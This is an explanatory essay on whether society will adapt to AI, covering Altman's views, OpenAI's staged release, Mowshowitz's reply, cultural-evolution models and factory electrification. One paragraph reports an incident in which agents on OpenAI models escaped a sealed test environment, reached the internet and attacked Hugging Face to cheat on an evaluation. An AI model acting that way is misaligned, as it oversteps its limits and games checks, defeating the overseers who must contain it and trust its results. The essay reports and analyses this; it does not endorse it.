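# Will society adapt to AI? Human adaptability and collective learning as grounds for confidence

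## What does it mean to say that society will adapt to AI?

Many people expect society to adapt to artificial intelligence (AI) as it adapted to electricity, cars and the internet. On this view, people adjust to new machines, groups learn from what goes wrong, and after some years the machines seem ordinary. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expressed this view in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay on his personal blog. He wrote that technological progress will keep accelerating and that people will still be "capable of adapting to almost anything".

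The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the word "singularity" in a 2005 book. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Kurzweil meant an unmistakable break, when machine intelligence overtakes humanity and nobody can predict where technology will go next. Altman expects a milder change, in which "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". People marvel that a program can write a good paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a good novel. He grants that whole classes of jobs will go, but argues that people found new work after the industrial revolution and will again find new things to do and want. He expects them to make plenty of mistakes with AI, some of them bad, and to learn from them.

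Altman already held this view in 2023, when he told TIME, half a year after ChatGPT came out, that "society is capable of adapting." He also has a product to sell, and James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called him "hardly a disinterested observer." Pethokoukis read the essay as a reply to public unease, since Pew had found that 17 percent of Americans were positive about AI, compared with 56 percent of experts. He is still sympathetic to the gentle forecast, because important technologies have taken a while to spread from the laboratory to the wider economy.

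### Models, agents and alignment

AI models are programs that get their abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's output fits the data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of internet text only to predict the next word, and it could write passable prose. GPT-2 was then a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. In September 2026, the frontier included OpenAI's Astra.

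GPT-2 only produced text in reply to text. To make an AI agent, developers connect a model to software tools, such as a web browser, and give it a goal, which it pursues over many steps with little or no human direction. An agent can book a train ticket, for example, whereas a chatbot would only explain how to do it.

Altman's confidence that society will adapt depends on first solving the alignment problem, a condition that people who quote him often omit. Solving it means making AI systems reliably pursue what people want from them, and Altman specifies what people want collectively and over the long term. He expects society to learn quickly in the a second step, when developers make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) cheap and widely available. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he told Fortune in the autumn of 2026, "We have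 not solved alignment," and added that no other lab had either.

### The case for releasing models in steps

OpenAI has built a policy on the same confidence, and first stated that policy with GPT-2. In February 2019 it withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, and published a much smaller version. It said this would also give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications of such systems. In May OpenAI named the method "staged release". It would publish a family of models from small to large, so that people could assess each one and study its effects before the next came out.

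OpenAI and its research partners learned some things during the pauses. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that partners at Cornell showed readers news articles that a person had picked from GPT-2's output. In one group, 72 percent judged these articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that research of this kind made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. It also found that automatic detectors of machine-written text were accurate in the low to mid 90s, in percentage terms, and thought a working system would likely need at least 99.9 percent. It concluded that detectors would need help from human judgment and from metadata, the information that accompanies a text.

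Better evidence for the policy came from GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020. The company had prepared for political disinformation and had capped the length of the model's output. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI admitted that the caps had made little difference to rule-breaking. It had also found after release that much of the misuse was of kinds it had not expected or had thought rare, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had stopped hundreds of such users. But these harms were small, frequent and easy to see, and people learn fastest from harms of that kind.

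OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the classic form of the argument. It says that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and pass regulation. It also lets society and AI "co-evolve" while the stakes are low, so that nobody has only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI added that it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits.

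OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argued that theory alone cannot predict every alignment problem, so developers must test systems in the real world. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* dryly remarked that this "aligns well with their commercial strategy". An opinion writer in The Hill complained that Altman never explains how repeated release makes AI safer. That complaint goes too far for misuse, since the GPT-3 record shows how developers can watch what users do and then change the rules and filters. It has more force for a model that itself acts against its makers' wishes.

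In December 2025, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman still called stepwise release "one of our best decisions ever" and said the world had done a good job so far of limiting the downsides. He most recently restated the strategy in full in April 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) says that society must "contend with each successive level of AI capability, understand it, integrate it", and that this takes time. Altman called the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but wrote that this worry led OpenAI to the strategy of stepwise release, and added that the company does not rely on that strategy alone.

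In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, broke out of a sealed testing environment. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI could still shut them down, and Brian Jackson, an analyst Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that the models were working on a task humans had set. Altman, in the interview Mint reported, nevertheless called the episode the "biggest single redirection" in the company's safeguards and policy.

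Altman's later statements show this redirection. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an argument that people can control and monitor it. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability, and they say even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control. This last point revises the 2025 plan, in which society could begin adapting once alignment was solved.

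Altman's position on ordinary harms has not changed. In an October interview with Politico, quoted in Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things*, he said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits, and he refused to give up broad access in exchange for a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams. Sunil (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* that he draws the line at catastrophe and loss of control. The incidents have therefore led the doctrine to treat two kinds of harm differently. Society may learn about scams by living through them, but developers must show in advance that they can keep control of their systems. This distinction makes sense because the agents in the July failure escaped during a test, before any release, and stepwise release gives the public no practice with that sort of failure.

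### Four meanings of "adapt"

The word "adapt" can mean at least four different things, and Altman's essay refers to all four. When he writes that people "assimilate new tools quickly", he is talking about adoption, the decision of people or organisations to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider process by which a technology spreads, including the changes in work and organisation that people need to make to use it well. When he writes that most people are "pretty used to" AI, he means normalisation, in which something new comes to feel ordinary, whether or not anyone has reduced its risks. His hope for "minimal downside" concerns adaptation in the narrow sense that researchers on the subject now use, which is changes that reduce the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. His remarks about a new social contract concern how to share costs and gains fairly.

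Social media shows that people can adopt a technology and get used to it without reducing its harm. Altman calls social media feeds misaligned AI because their algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling, but do it by exploiting something in the brain that overrides what those people want in the long run. Billions of people use the feeds, and they no longer seem strange. Yet the harm Altman describes remains, and it falls on users and their families while the companies that run the feeds keep much of the gain. A school that makes pupils leave their phones at the door reduces the harm a little without increasing adoption.

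The example also shows how evidence for one achievement can be mistaken for evidence of another. The calm that followed past panics over new media is evidence of normalisation, but showing safety takes a further argument. A fair division of harms and benefits is a separate achievement. When Altman said that the world should accept some bad things, Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress answered that the industry was asking the public to put up with them for the sake of "massive profits", according to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'*. His complaint would still apply if society were certain to recover from all of them.

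### The argument in five premises

Altman never lays out his argument step by step, and neither do most people who share his confidence. The steps, put in order, are as follows.

1. Groups of people learn. They pool what individuals find out and build on it.
2. Societies absorbed earlier technologies, including some that frightened people.
3. People survive the mistakes they make with a technology and can correct them.
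4. Learning keeps pace with the technology.
5. AI resembles the earlier technologies closely enough for their history to serve as a guide.

Therefore society will adapt to AI.

The argument infers that society will adapt to AI from the historical record and AI's resemblance to earlier technologies. The other premises explain why the past went as well as it did. Survival and the pace of learning also depend on each other. A society can learn slowly if its mistakes are small, but no speed of learning helps after a failure that leaves it unable to correct its course. The conclusion also depends on what "absorbed" means. If societies "absorbed" cars only in the sense that everyone came to drive and stopped noticing, the argument supports expecting the same for AI, but it gives no reason to expect that harms comparable to road deaths will be limited.

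Altman is least sure of the premise about pace. In December 2025 he told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that the rate of change worried him and that one could imagine OpenAI failing to give people "time to adapt", Fortune (2025) reported. By late 2026 his warning was stronger. He said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, as quoted in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Other optimists defend the premises about pace and resemblance with more conviction, notably Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread through the economy over decades.

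### Mowshowitz's reply

The fullest response to the essay is Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, which goes through it nearly line by line. Mowshowitz thanks Altman for publishing the essay but objects to almost everything in it.

Mowshowitz's bluntest objection is that people may not survive their mistakes. He compares some events to decapitation, which nobody can adapt to because it kills them. People could also lose more slowly, he adds, if something took the resources they need to live or outcompeted them. The logic can't be refuted, and Altman no longer resists it. In the interview that Mint reported, Altman called a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade unacceptable. The two men still disagree about how likely such an outcome is. On that question, Mowshowitz offers little beyond his statement that things go badly by default.

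Mowshowitz spends more effort on comparing AI with earlier technologies. Earlier tools made people more capable, and people then found new things to do. He argues that the systems Altman forecasts are "not a mere tool", because they would be better than people at the new jobs too. His example is chess, where humans beat the programs at first. Then the programs won, though for a short time a human and a program together still beat a program alone. After that, the human added nothing. He believes medical diagnosis is going the same way.

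This objection has force only if the forecast is right. Altman predicts robots and then superintelligence within about ten years, and Mowshowitz asks how anyone can believe that and also expect people to carry on much as before. Altman needs to answer this question, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't, because they reject the forecast.

Altman predicts that the pace of change will feel "impressive but manageable" to people living through it. Mowshowitz thinks change will come too fast for people to manage. Altman also offers the public's calm as a sign that people adjust, but Mowshowitz replies that people are "used to" AI only in the sense that they mostly ignore it. He admits that he had not found time to learn what the newest models could do. He thinks there were few AI-driven scams and fakes in mid-2025 because few people had yet worked out what was possible. If he is right, the calm of that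 period is not evidence that learning had kept up with AI. One can test his explanation by watching whether misuse grows as more people learn what AI can do.

Mowshowitz challenges the premise that groups learn by asking why anyone should expect society to be resilient in this situation, and what "society" even means once the most capable agents in it are AIs. He also doubts that people can currently hold a serious conversation about such questions, and notes that Altman calls for a conversation about the limits on AI but declines to start it. The only premise Mowshowitz doesn't challenge is the historical record, though he is exasperated by what people infer from it.

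One of his questions, about who decides, falls outside the five premises. Altman wants AI to act on what people collectively want, and he also wants individual users to have great freedom. These aims conflict, so somebody has to decide how far each gives way. The question also matters for the fair sharing of gains. Mowshowitz expects that a very rich world would treat its poorer members rather well, but he sees nothing that would force it to.

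He concedes that if people come through the transition alive, richer and still in control, they can muddle along and repair things afterwards, much as Altman says. But he doubts that anyone knows how to get them through it that way.

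## How do human groups learn, and what limits their speed?

Altman's argument rests first on the premise that groups of people learn. Historians, anthropologists and biologists have studied group learning for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and some of their findings make optimism harder to defend.

The historian David Christian uses the term "collective learning" for the human ability to pool knowledge and pass it on. In a passage from his 2004 book *Maps of Time*, reproduced in New Learning Online's *Christian Explains the Uniqueness of the Learning Species*, he explains that language is precise enough for people to build up a common store of knowledge, and that what each person adds can remain available to later generations. In *Collective Learning as a Key Concept in Big History*, the historian David Baker adds that each generation must gain more innovations than the next one loses.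 A group that forgets as fast as it discovers therefore fails to learn, even if its members share everything they know.

Biologists and anthropologists use "culture" to mean whatever people learn from one another, and many consider it a second system of inheritance alongside genes. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) gives the usual reasons for expecting culture to evolve faster than genes. Genes pass only from parent to child, while people also learn from friends and strangers their own age. New genetic variants arise by blind mutation, while a person can improve a tool on purpose before anyone else copies it.

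### From trial and error to cumulative culture

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that no individual is nearly clever enough to account for how well people adapt. Their best evidence comes from stranded explorers. Sir John Franklin's expedition set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island in the Arctic. The men had about two years to work out how to live there, but all of them died from starvation, scurvy and perhaps lead from their food tins. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to sew skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and his whole crew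 survived.

Sick and starving men are not a fair test of what a healthy group could invent, but these skills were too hard for anyone to work out in a season. To kill a seal in winter, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, check by smell that the seal still used it, probe the shape of the ice below with a curved piece of antler, and wait motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, with a harpoon made of antler, bear bone and sinew.

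Human groups build up skills through several kinds of learning. A person can learn by trial, for example by eating an unfamiliar plant and waiting to see whether it makes them ill. Copying someone else is easier, but the copier also picks up their mistakes. People can also copy selectively, by imitating whoever does best or copying only when they can't easily find out for themselves. When people improve what they have copied and others copy the improved version, knowledge accumulates. Researchers call the result cumulative culture, meaning skills that no one person could invent in a lifetime.

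Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* that many animals have local traditions but hardly any have cumulative ones. Their example is an early human who learns to knock flakes off a stone. Companions who merely spend time near the right stones may discover flaking too, but each starts from nothing, so any improvement is lost when its inventor dies. If they can learn the technique by watching, they can build on what the inventor had already worked out.

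The kayak keel shows how slowly and accidentally improvements can accumulate. When guns reached West Greenland, Boyd and colleagues write, Inuit hunters could not fire them from a kayak because it veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then fixed a half-submerged board to the stern, imitating a ship's rudder, but it was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway. Embarrassed by how crude their boards were, they hid them below the waterline and found that this steadied the kayak enough to shoot from. Further small improvements took another fifty years.

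### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) showed that a species that copies does not necessarily do better than one that doesn't, even though copying takes less effort than finding things out. His model used an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves, which takes more effort but always leads them to the right behaviour. The others copy a random member of the previous generation. Natural selection favours whichever way of learning leaves more offspring.

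Suppose the right behaviour gives an animal a benefit *b*. Learning it alone reduces that benefit by *c*, while copying it doesn't reduce the benefit at all. In each generation the environment changes with probability *u*, and when it does, the old behaviour becomes worthless. (In the original model, wrong behaviour carries a penalty and half of the disturbances leave the environment unchanged, but the algebra is the same.) An animal that learns for itself always gets *b* − *c*. A copier gets *bq* on average, where *q* is the probability that the copied behaviour is still right.

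To find *q*, let *p* be the share of the population that learns for itself. With probability *p*, the copier has picked an animal that learned first-hand and was right at the time. With probability 1 − *p* it has picked another copier, who was right with probability *q*. Either way the behaviour is useful now only if the environment has not changed since, so

*q* = (1 − *u*) [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*]

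which gives

*q* = (1 − *u*)*p* / (1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*)).

If *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, animals that learn for themselves get 8. The first copier can copy only these first-hand learners, so it gets 10 × (1 − *u*), which is more than 8 only if *u* is below 0.2. In general, copying can spread only if *u* is below *c*/*b*. If the world changes faster than that, even the first copier does worse than the animals that learn for themselves.

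Now let *u* be 0.1. The first copier gets 9, so copying spreads. As copiers multiply, each is more likely to copy another copier and so to get older information that has come down a longer chain. Copying stops spreading when *q* has fallen to 0.8, because copiers then get 8, the same as animals that learn for themselves. About 44 percent of the population still learns for itself at that point. Everyone averages 8, the same as if no animal had ever copied another.

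This is Rogers' paradox. Natural selection favours copying at every step until the population settles, and the population ends up no better off. Changing the speed of the environment, with the same values of *b* and *c*, alters only how many have to do the finding out:

| Chance of change per generation (*u*) | Share who learn for themselves | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 8 |
| 0.05 | 21% | 8 |
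| 0.10 | 44% | 8 |
| 0.15 | 71% | 8 |
| 0.20 or more | 100% | 8 |

Laland (2004) compares people who learn for themselves to producers of information and copiers to scroungers, who do well only while they are rare. *Model 18*, a tutorial on such models, explains that the result is called a paradox because it contradicts the common claim that culture benefits individuals and populations on average.

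Rogers also calculated how slowly the environment must change for a population that mostly copies to stay well adapted to it. If nine in ten individuals copy, and the correlation between their behavior and the behavior that suits the environment is 0.9, the environment can change only once every 162 generations on average, which for humans is nearly 4,700 years. He thought this might explain why the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, choose their prey much as a model without any culture predicts. The supply of each kind of food may change too fast for tradition to help much. Hunting techniques go out of date slowly and are hard to discover alone, so he expected people to copy those.

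### How selective copying resolves the paradox

Rogers thought human culture was obviously useful, so he concluded that his model was missing something. He listed four things he had left out. His copiers do not favour successful individuals, do not favour behaviour that works, and never improve what they copy. His animals also do not choose between copying and finding out for themselves based on how good their own information is.

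Drawing on a 1995 result by Boyd and Richerson, Boyd and colleagues explain that copying helps a population only if it makes the population better at producing useful knowledge, not if it merely saves effort. A hunter who can copy others can be selective about when he learns for himself. If he happens to see how the colour of the ice relates to its strength just after a thaw, he learns from that. Otherwise he does what others do. Because individuals learn first-hand when it is easy and accurate, the average discovery takes less effort and is more accurate, and the whole population does better than one that never copies.

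*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed a simpler rule. A critical learner copies first, checks whether the result is satisfactory, and learns for itself only if it isn't. In the example above, with *u* = 0.1, copied behaviour fails critical learners one time in ten. They learn for themselves only in those cases, which lowers the payoff by 2 each time, so the average payoff is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. *Rogers' paradox*, a chapter of an online textbook, simulates this with 1,000 individuals over 200 generations, in an environment with a one-in-five chance of changing each generation. The critical learners took over almost completely and raised the average payoff above that of a population of individual learners.

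The paradox also arises in a more realistic model, where individuals live at particular places and learn from those around them. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) found that plain copying could spread in this model even while it lowered the population's average fitness. Selective strategies solved the problem there too.

Enquist and colleagues found that critical copying is a stable strategy unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying is much more burdensome than learning for oneself. It also depends on people noticing failures. If critical learners in the example above noticed only one failure in ten and otherwise carried on as before, their average payoff would drop to about 5.2, which is worse than in a population where nobody copied. This matters a good deal for AI, because a student who copies a classmate's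 way of using a chatbot finds out at once whether the essay got written, but may take years to find out whether she can still write one without it.

Accumulation is the other way to resolve the paradox. Boyd and colleagues use bows as an example. A small random change to a decent bow improves it about half the time, while a large change usually makes it worse, so adjusting a good bow is much easier than designing one from scratch. People can start from their elders' best bow, while an animal that can't copy has to start over in every generation.

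Learning from others has a drawback. To inherit complicated skills, people must often copy what others do without knowing why, even against their own judgment. When an adult in an experiment opens a puzzle box and adds some pointless steps, children copy those steps too, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. In Fiji, food taboos keep pregnant women away from fish that may carry toxins, although the women give quite different reasons for the taboos. This habit of trust also leads people to adopt harmful customs when the harm is not obvious, especially if someone they admire has adopted them.

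### Lost skills in Tasmania and Greenland

Groups also lose knowledge. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, the islanders' tools gradually became simpler. In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributed this to the island's small population. Most pupils fall a little short of the best craftsman they try to copy, but occasionally one surpasses him. A small population may have too few of these exceptional pupils to make up for the others' errors, in which case difficult skills decay while easy ones survive. On this account, a society's inventiveness depends on how many people it has and how well it connects them. Henrich later called such a society a "collective brain".

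In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not support the claim that population size explains past changes in cultural complexity. The dispute matters because the collective brain has become a popular reason for optimism, on the reasoning that more people, better connected, should learn faster. If Vaesen and colleagues are right, the number of people alone is a poor guide to how fast a group learns.

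Boyd and colleagues describe the better documented case, the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the group's older, knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, no bows and no fishing spears of the kind other Inuit used. People remembered that such tools existed but could not make them. Fish and caribou were plentiful, but the group could hardly catch the fish and could not hunt the caribou, and its numbers fell. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the skills, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population grew again.

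The Polar Inuit case shows that a group can know exactly what it has lost and still be unable to get it back without outside help. The Polar Inuit had neighbours who still had the skills, but a society that let a skill lapse everywhere at once, say because machines had taken over the work, would have to rely on its records. The case doesn't settle the argument about population size, because the people the group lost included its experts.

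### How fast does culture change?

Perreault was the first to test systematically whether culture changes faster than biology. From archaeological reports, he gathered 573 rates of change in artefacts, for measurements such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pots and the depth of pit houses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. He expressed both in darwins, a unit biologists use for proportional change. A trait that grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) in a million years changes at a rate of one darwin.

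Rates of change look higher over short intervals, so comparing the averages directly would mislead. Traits fluctuate or stay the same, so a finch's beak can change visibly from one year to the next but hardly differ after a thousand years. Perreault found the same effect in artefacts, so he fitted one line relating rate to interval for animals and another for artefacts, then compared the two at equal intervals. Over about a month, both change by around 1 percent. The typical change over a year is 1.4 percent for animals and 2.2 percent for artefacts, and over a thousand years it is 6 percent and 42 percent. Culture changes faster, but its advantage is small at first and grows over centuries.

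These figures probably understate how fast culture changes. Perreault used only places where the same population seemed to have stayed put, and archaeologists easily mistake a sudden change of tools for the arrival of a new people, so his sample misses the quickest changes. *Time-averaging slows down rates of change in the archaeological record* describes how objects from different periods get mixed in the same layer of soil, which makes change look slower than it was. However, the effect of short intervals partly explains why recent technology seems to change so much faster than ancient technology, since we measure recent change over years and ancient change over centuries.

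In 2020, Ben Lambert of Imperial College London and colleagues found that modern culture changes surprisingly slowly, at about the same rate as animals such as Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth. According to Inside Science, they tracked the musical content of pop songs in the American charts from 1960 to 2010, the topics of novels from 1840 to 1890 and of British Medical Journal articles from 1960 to 2008, and the size of car models sold in the United States from 1950 to 2010. The researchers attributed the slow pace to "some constraining force", as quoted in Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*. They think that taste mostly keeps songs and cars near a popular norm, which itself shifts occasionally.

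The finding is less deflating than it sounds, because modern culture kept pace with some of the fastest-evolving animals on record. Scientific American noted that biologists had studied these species in the hope of watching evolution happen within decades, and that Lambert's team regards their rates of change as close to the upper limit for living things. The team also measured in haldanes, a unit of change per generation that Perreault had avoided because nobody knows how long a generation of culture is.

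Neither study measured adaptation in the sense of reducing harm. A longer arrowhead is not necessarily better, and a bigger car may be more dangerous to people outside it. Perreault says it is unclear how far his results extend to norms, institutions and political structures. Those are mostly what a society has to change when a new technology causes trouble.

### What this means for fast technological change

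The *u* in Rogers' model can be read loosely as the speed at which a new technology makes existing know-how obsolete. Optimists then have a good reply to the fear that the world will change too fast for copying to work, which is that faster communication can make up for faster change. Boyd and Richerson point out that a "generation" in such models can be any round of copying, not just a human generation. If the environment has a 10 percent chance of changing each year, there is about an 88 percent chance that it has changed at least once since people's elders learned what they know twenty years ago. For people who copy what others learned last year, the chance is 10 percent. The internet has greatly shortened the rounds, and Christian says in *What Is Collective Learning?* that people can now improve and share knowledge more rapidly than ever before.

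Faster copying doesn't make testing faster. If a medicine does its damage after five years, people need five years to learn this from experience, however quickly they can then tell each other, and by then it may have reached everyone. In *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Henrich (2001) examined the S-shaped adoption curve familiar from more than 3,000 studies of innovation, which starts slowly, climbs steeply and then levels off. His models produced that curve only when selective copying outweighed learning from one's own results. Steep climbs in adoption, including the very steep ones for AI products, are therefore weak evidence that adopters have checked what they are adopting.

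Rogers' model also makes the optimistic assumption that first-hand learning always succeeds, for a fixed penalty, so the population never averages less than 8, however fast the world changes. People learning about a frontier AI model have no such guarantee. A user can judge whether the model wrote a decent letter, but can't find out alone whether it would help someone break into a hospital's computers. Only a few specialists can test for that, and everyone else has to copy their verdict. In this respect society is more like Franklin's crew than the snerdwumps, because it needs knowledge that nobody can work out alone in the time available.

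This argument rests on an analogy, and the models do not prove it. Rogers called his own model far too simple to describe human culture realistically. In his model, natural selection sets the balance between copying others and learning directly over many generations. People can change that balance within hours by reading a review or trying something themselves. They can also drop a habit and resume it later, which they cannot do with a gene. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) therefore argue in *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique* that the spread of culture depends on how well a habit sticks as well as on how easily it passes from person to person.

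Rogers also warned that his model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, where the value of an action depends on what others do. Much of the adaptation that AI requires depends on others in this way. A hospital can improve its own defences whatever other hospitals do, but a law on liability or a shared rule about when to release a model works only if enough others follow it. The model also assumes that the environment changes at a rate no animal can influence, whereas people are causing the changes from AI and could in principle slow them down.

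For Altman's argument, the most important gap in these models is that they assume errors never threaten the whole group's survival. In the models, every wrong choice lowers somebody's payoff, and the next generation starts as usual. Trial and error works for a group as long as its errors stay separate in this way. Rogers remarks that rats, which are very good at learning by trial, must sometimes eat poison. The species survives because one rat dies at a time and the others eat something else.

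## How long did earlier technologies take to absorb, and who paid?

Altman's second premise is that societies absorbed earlier technologies. Electricity is a favourite example, and its spread through American factories is recorded in detail. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used that record to explain why productivity across the American economy had hardly improved even though companies had been buying computers for years. He argued that electric power had been just as slow. In 1900, about twenty years after the first electric lamps and power stations, electric motors drove about 5 percent of the machinery in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

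### From line shafts to single motors

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one source of power, a steam engine or a water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts connected these "line shafts" to shorter shafts, and the shorter shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Belts to other floors ran through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread. All the shafts turned from morning until night, no matter how few machines were in use. If the engine or a shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

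Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Devine points out that this approach seemed reasonable at the time, because manufacturers knew the faults of shafts and belts and how to cope with them, and swapping the engine for a motor changed only what turned the shafts.

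In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed arranging machines in groups, with a short shaft and a motor for each group. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. Under this system, known as group drive, a department with no work could switch off its motor, and a broken shaft stopped only one workshop. Group drive also gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power was usually only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a large saving hardly affected prices.

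The last step was unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, and their reasoning was sound but incomplete. The machines in a group rarely all ran at full power at once, so separate motors often needed five to seven times as much total capacity as one shared motor.

The engineers were comparing the costs of power, but the big gains came from changes to the factory itself. Once the overhead shafts were gone, an owner could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Overhead cranes could run anywhere in the building, and the roof could be lighter because it no longer held up tons of steel. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. F. B. Crocker, a professor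 at Columbia University, collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers had chosen to electrify and were reporting to fellow enthusiasts, so their figures probably overstate the average gain.

Even so, anyone who attended engineering meetings could have known about the main benefit by 1901, long before most factories could make use of it. Engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine turned its line shafts with an electric motor until 1962.

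### Why the gain took forty years

The table below shows the delay for American manufacturing as a whole. The second column shows electric motors' share of all machine power, calculated by dividing their horsepower, from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, by Devine's totals. The last two columns are Devine's indexes, with 1879 set to 100.

| Year | Share of machine power from electric motors | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
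|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 the electric share rose tenfold, but output per hour rose by only 28 percent. Output per hour then rose by 72 percent in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades, but it began to rise in the 1920s.

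*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) measures total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

Factories were slow to benefit fully from electric motors mainly because the old steam-powered plants still worked. An owner could add a few motors cheaply, but this brought only a small gain. To get the large gain, he had to reorganise the work and build a new plant, usually on a single storey, with the machines in a line and no heavy shafts for the walls to support. Replacing the old plant did not pay as long as it made money, so owners added motors quickly, but factories designed around them spread slowly.

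Electricity from regional companies also became substantially cheaper in real terms only after 1914–1917, when large central stations overtook factories' own generators. This was partly due to politics, as the companies largely escaped regulation by towns and came under the states instead. Holding companies also raised the money for regional networks.

David and Wright give equal weight to a change in the labor market that had little to do with electricity. European immigration to the United States had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted it, and new laws then closed it off. After 1920, hourly industrial wages, adjusted for the general price level, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Workers changed jobs less often, and employers raised their hiring standards. These conditions suited fully electrified plants, where experienced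 staff were worth more because a disruption in one place could upset the whole flow of work. The 1920s were also good years for investment, so firms were building new plants anyway.

This makes the forty years a poor rule of thumb. If immigration had continued, or if cheap power had arrived in 1905, the surge might have come at another time or been smaller. David and Wright consider a purely technological explanation inadequate. Economists still often treat electricity's history as the model for other general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy and prompt further inventions.

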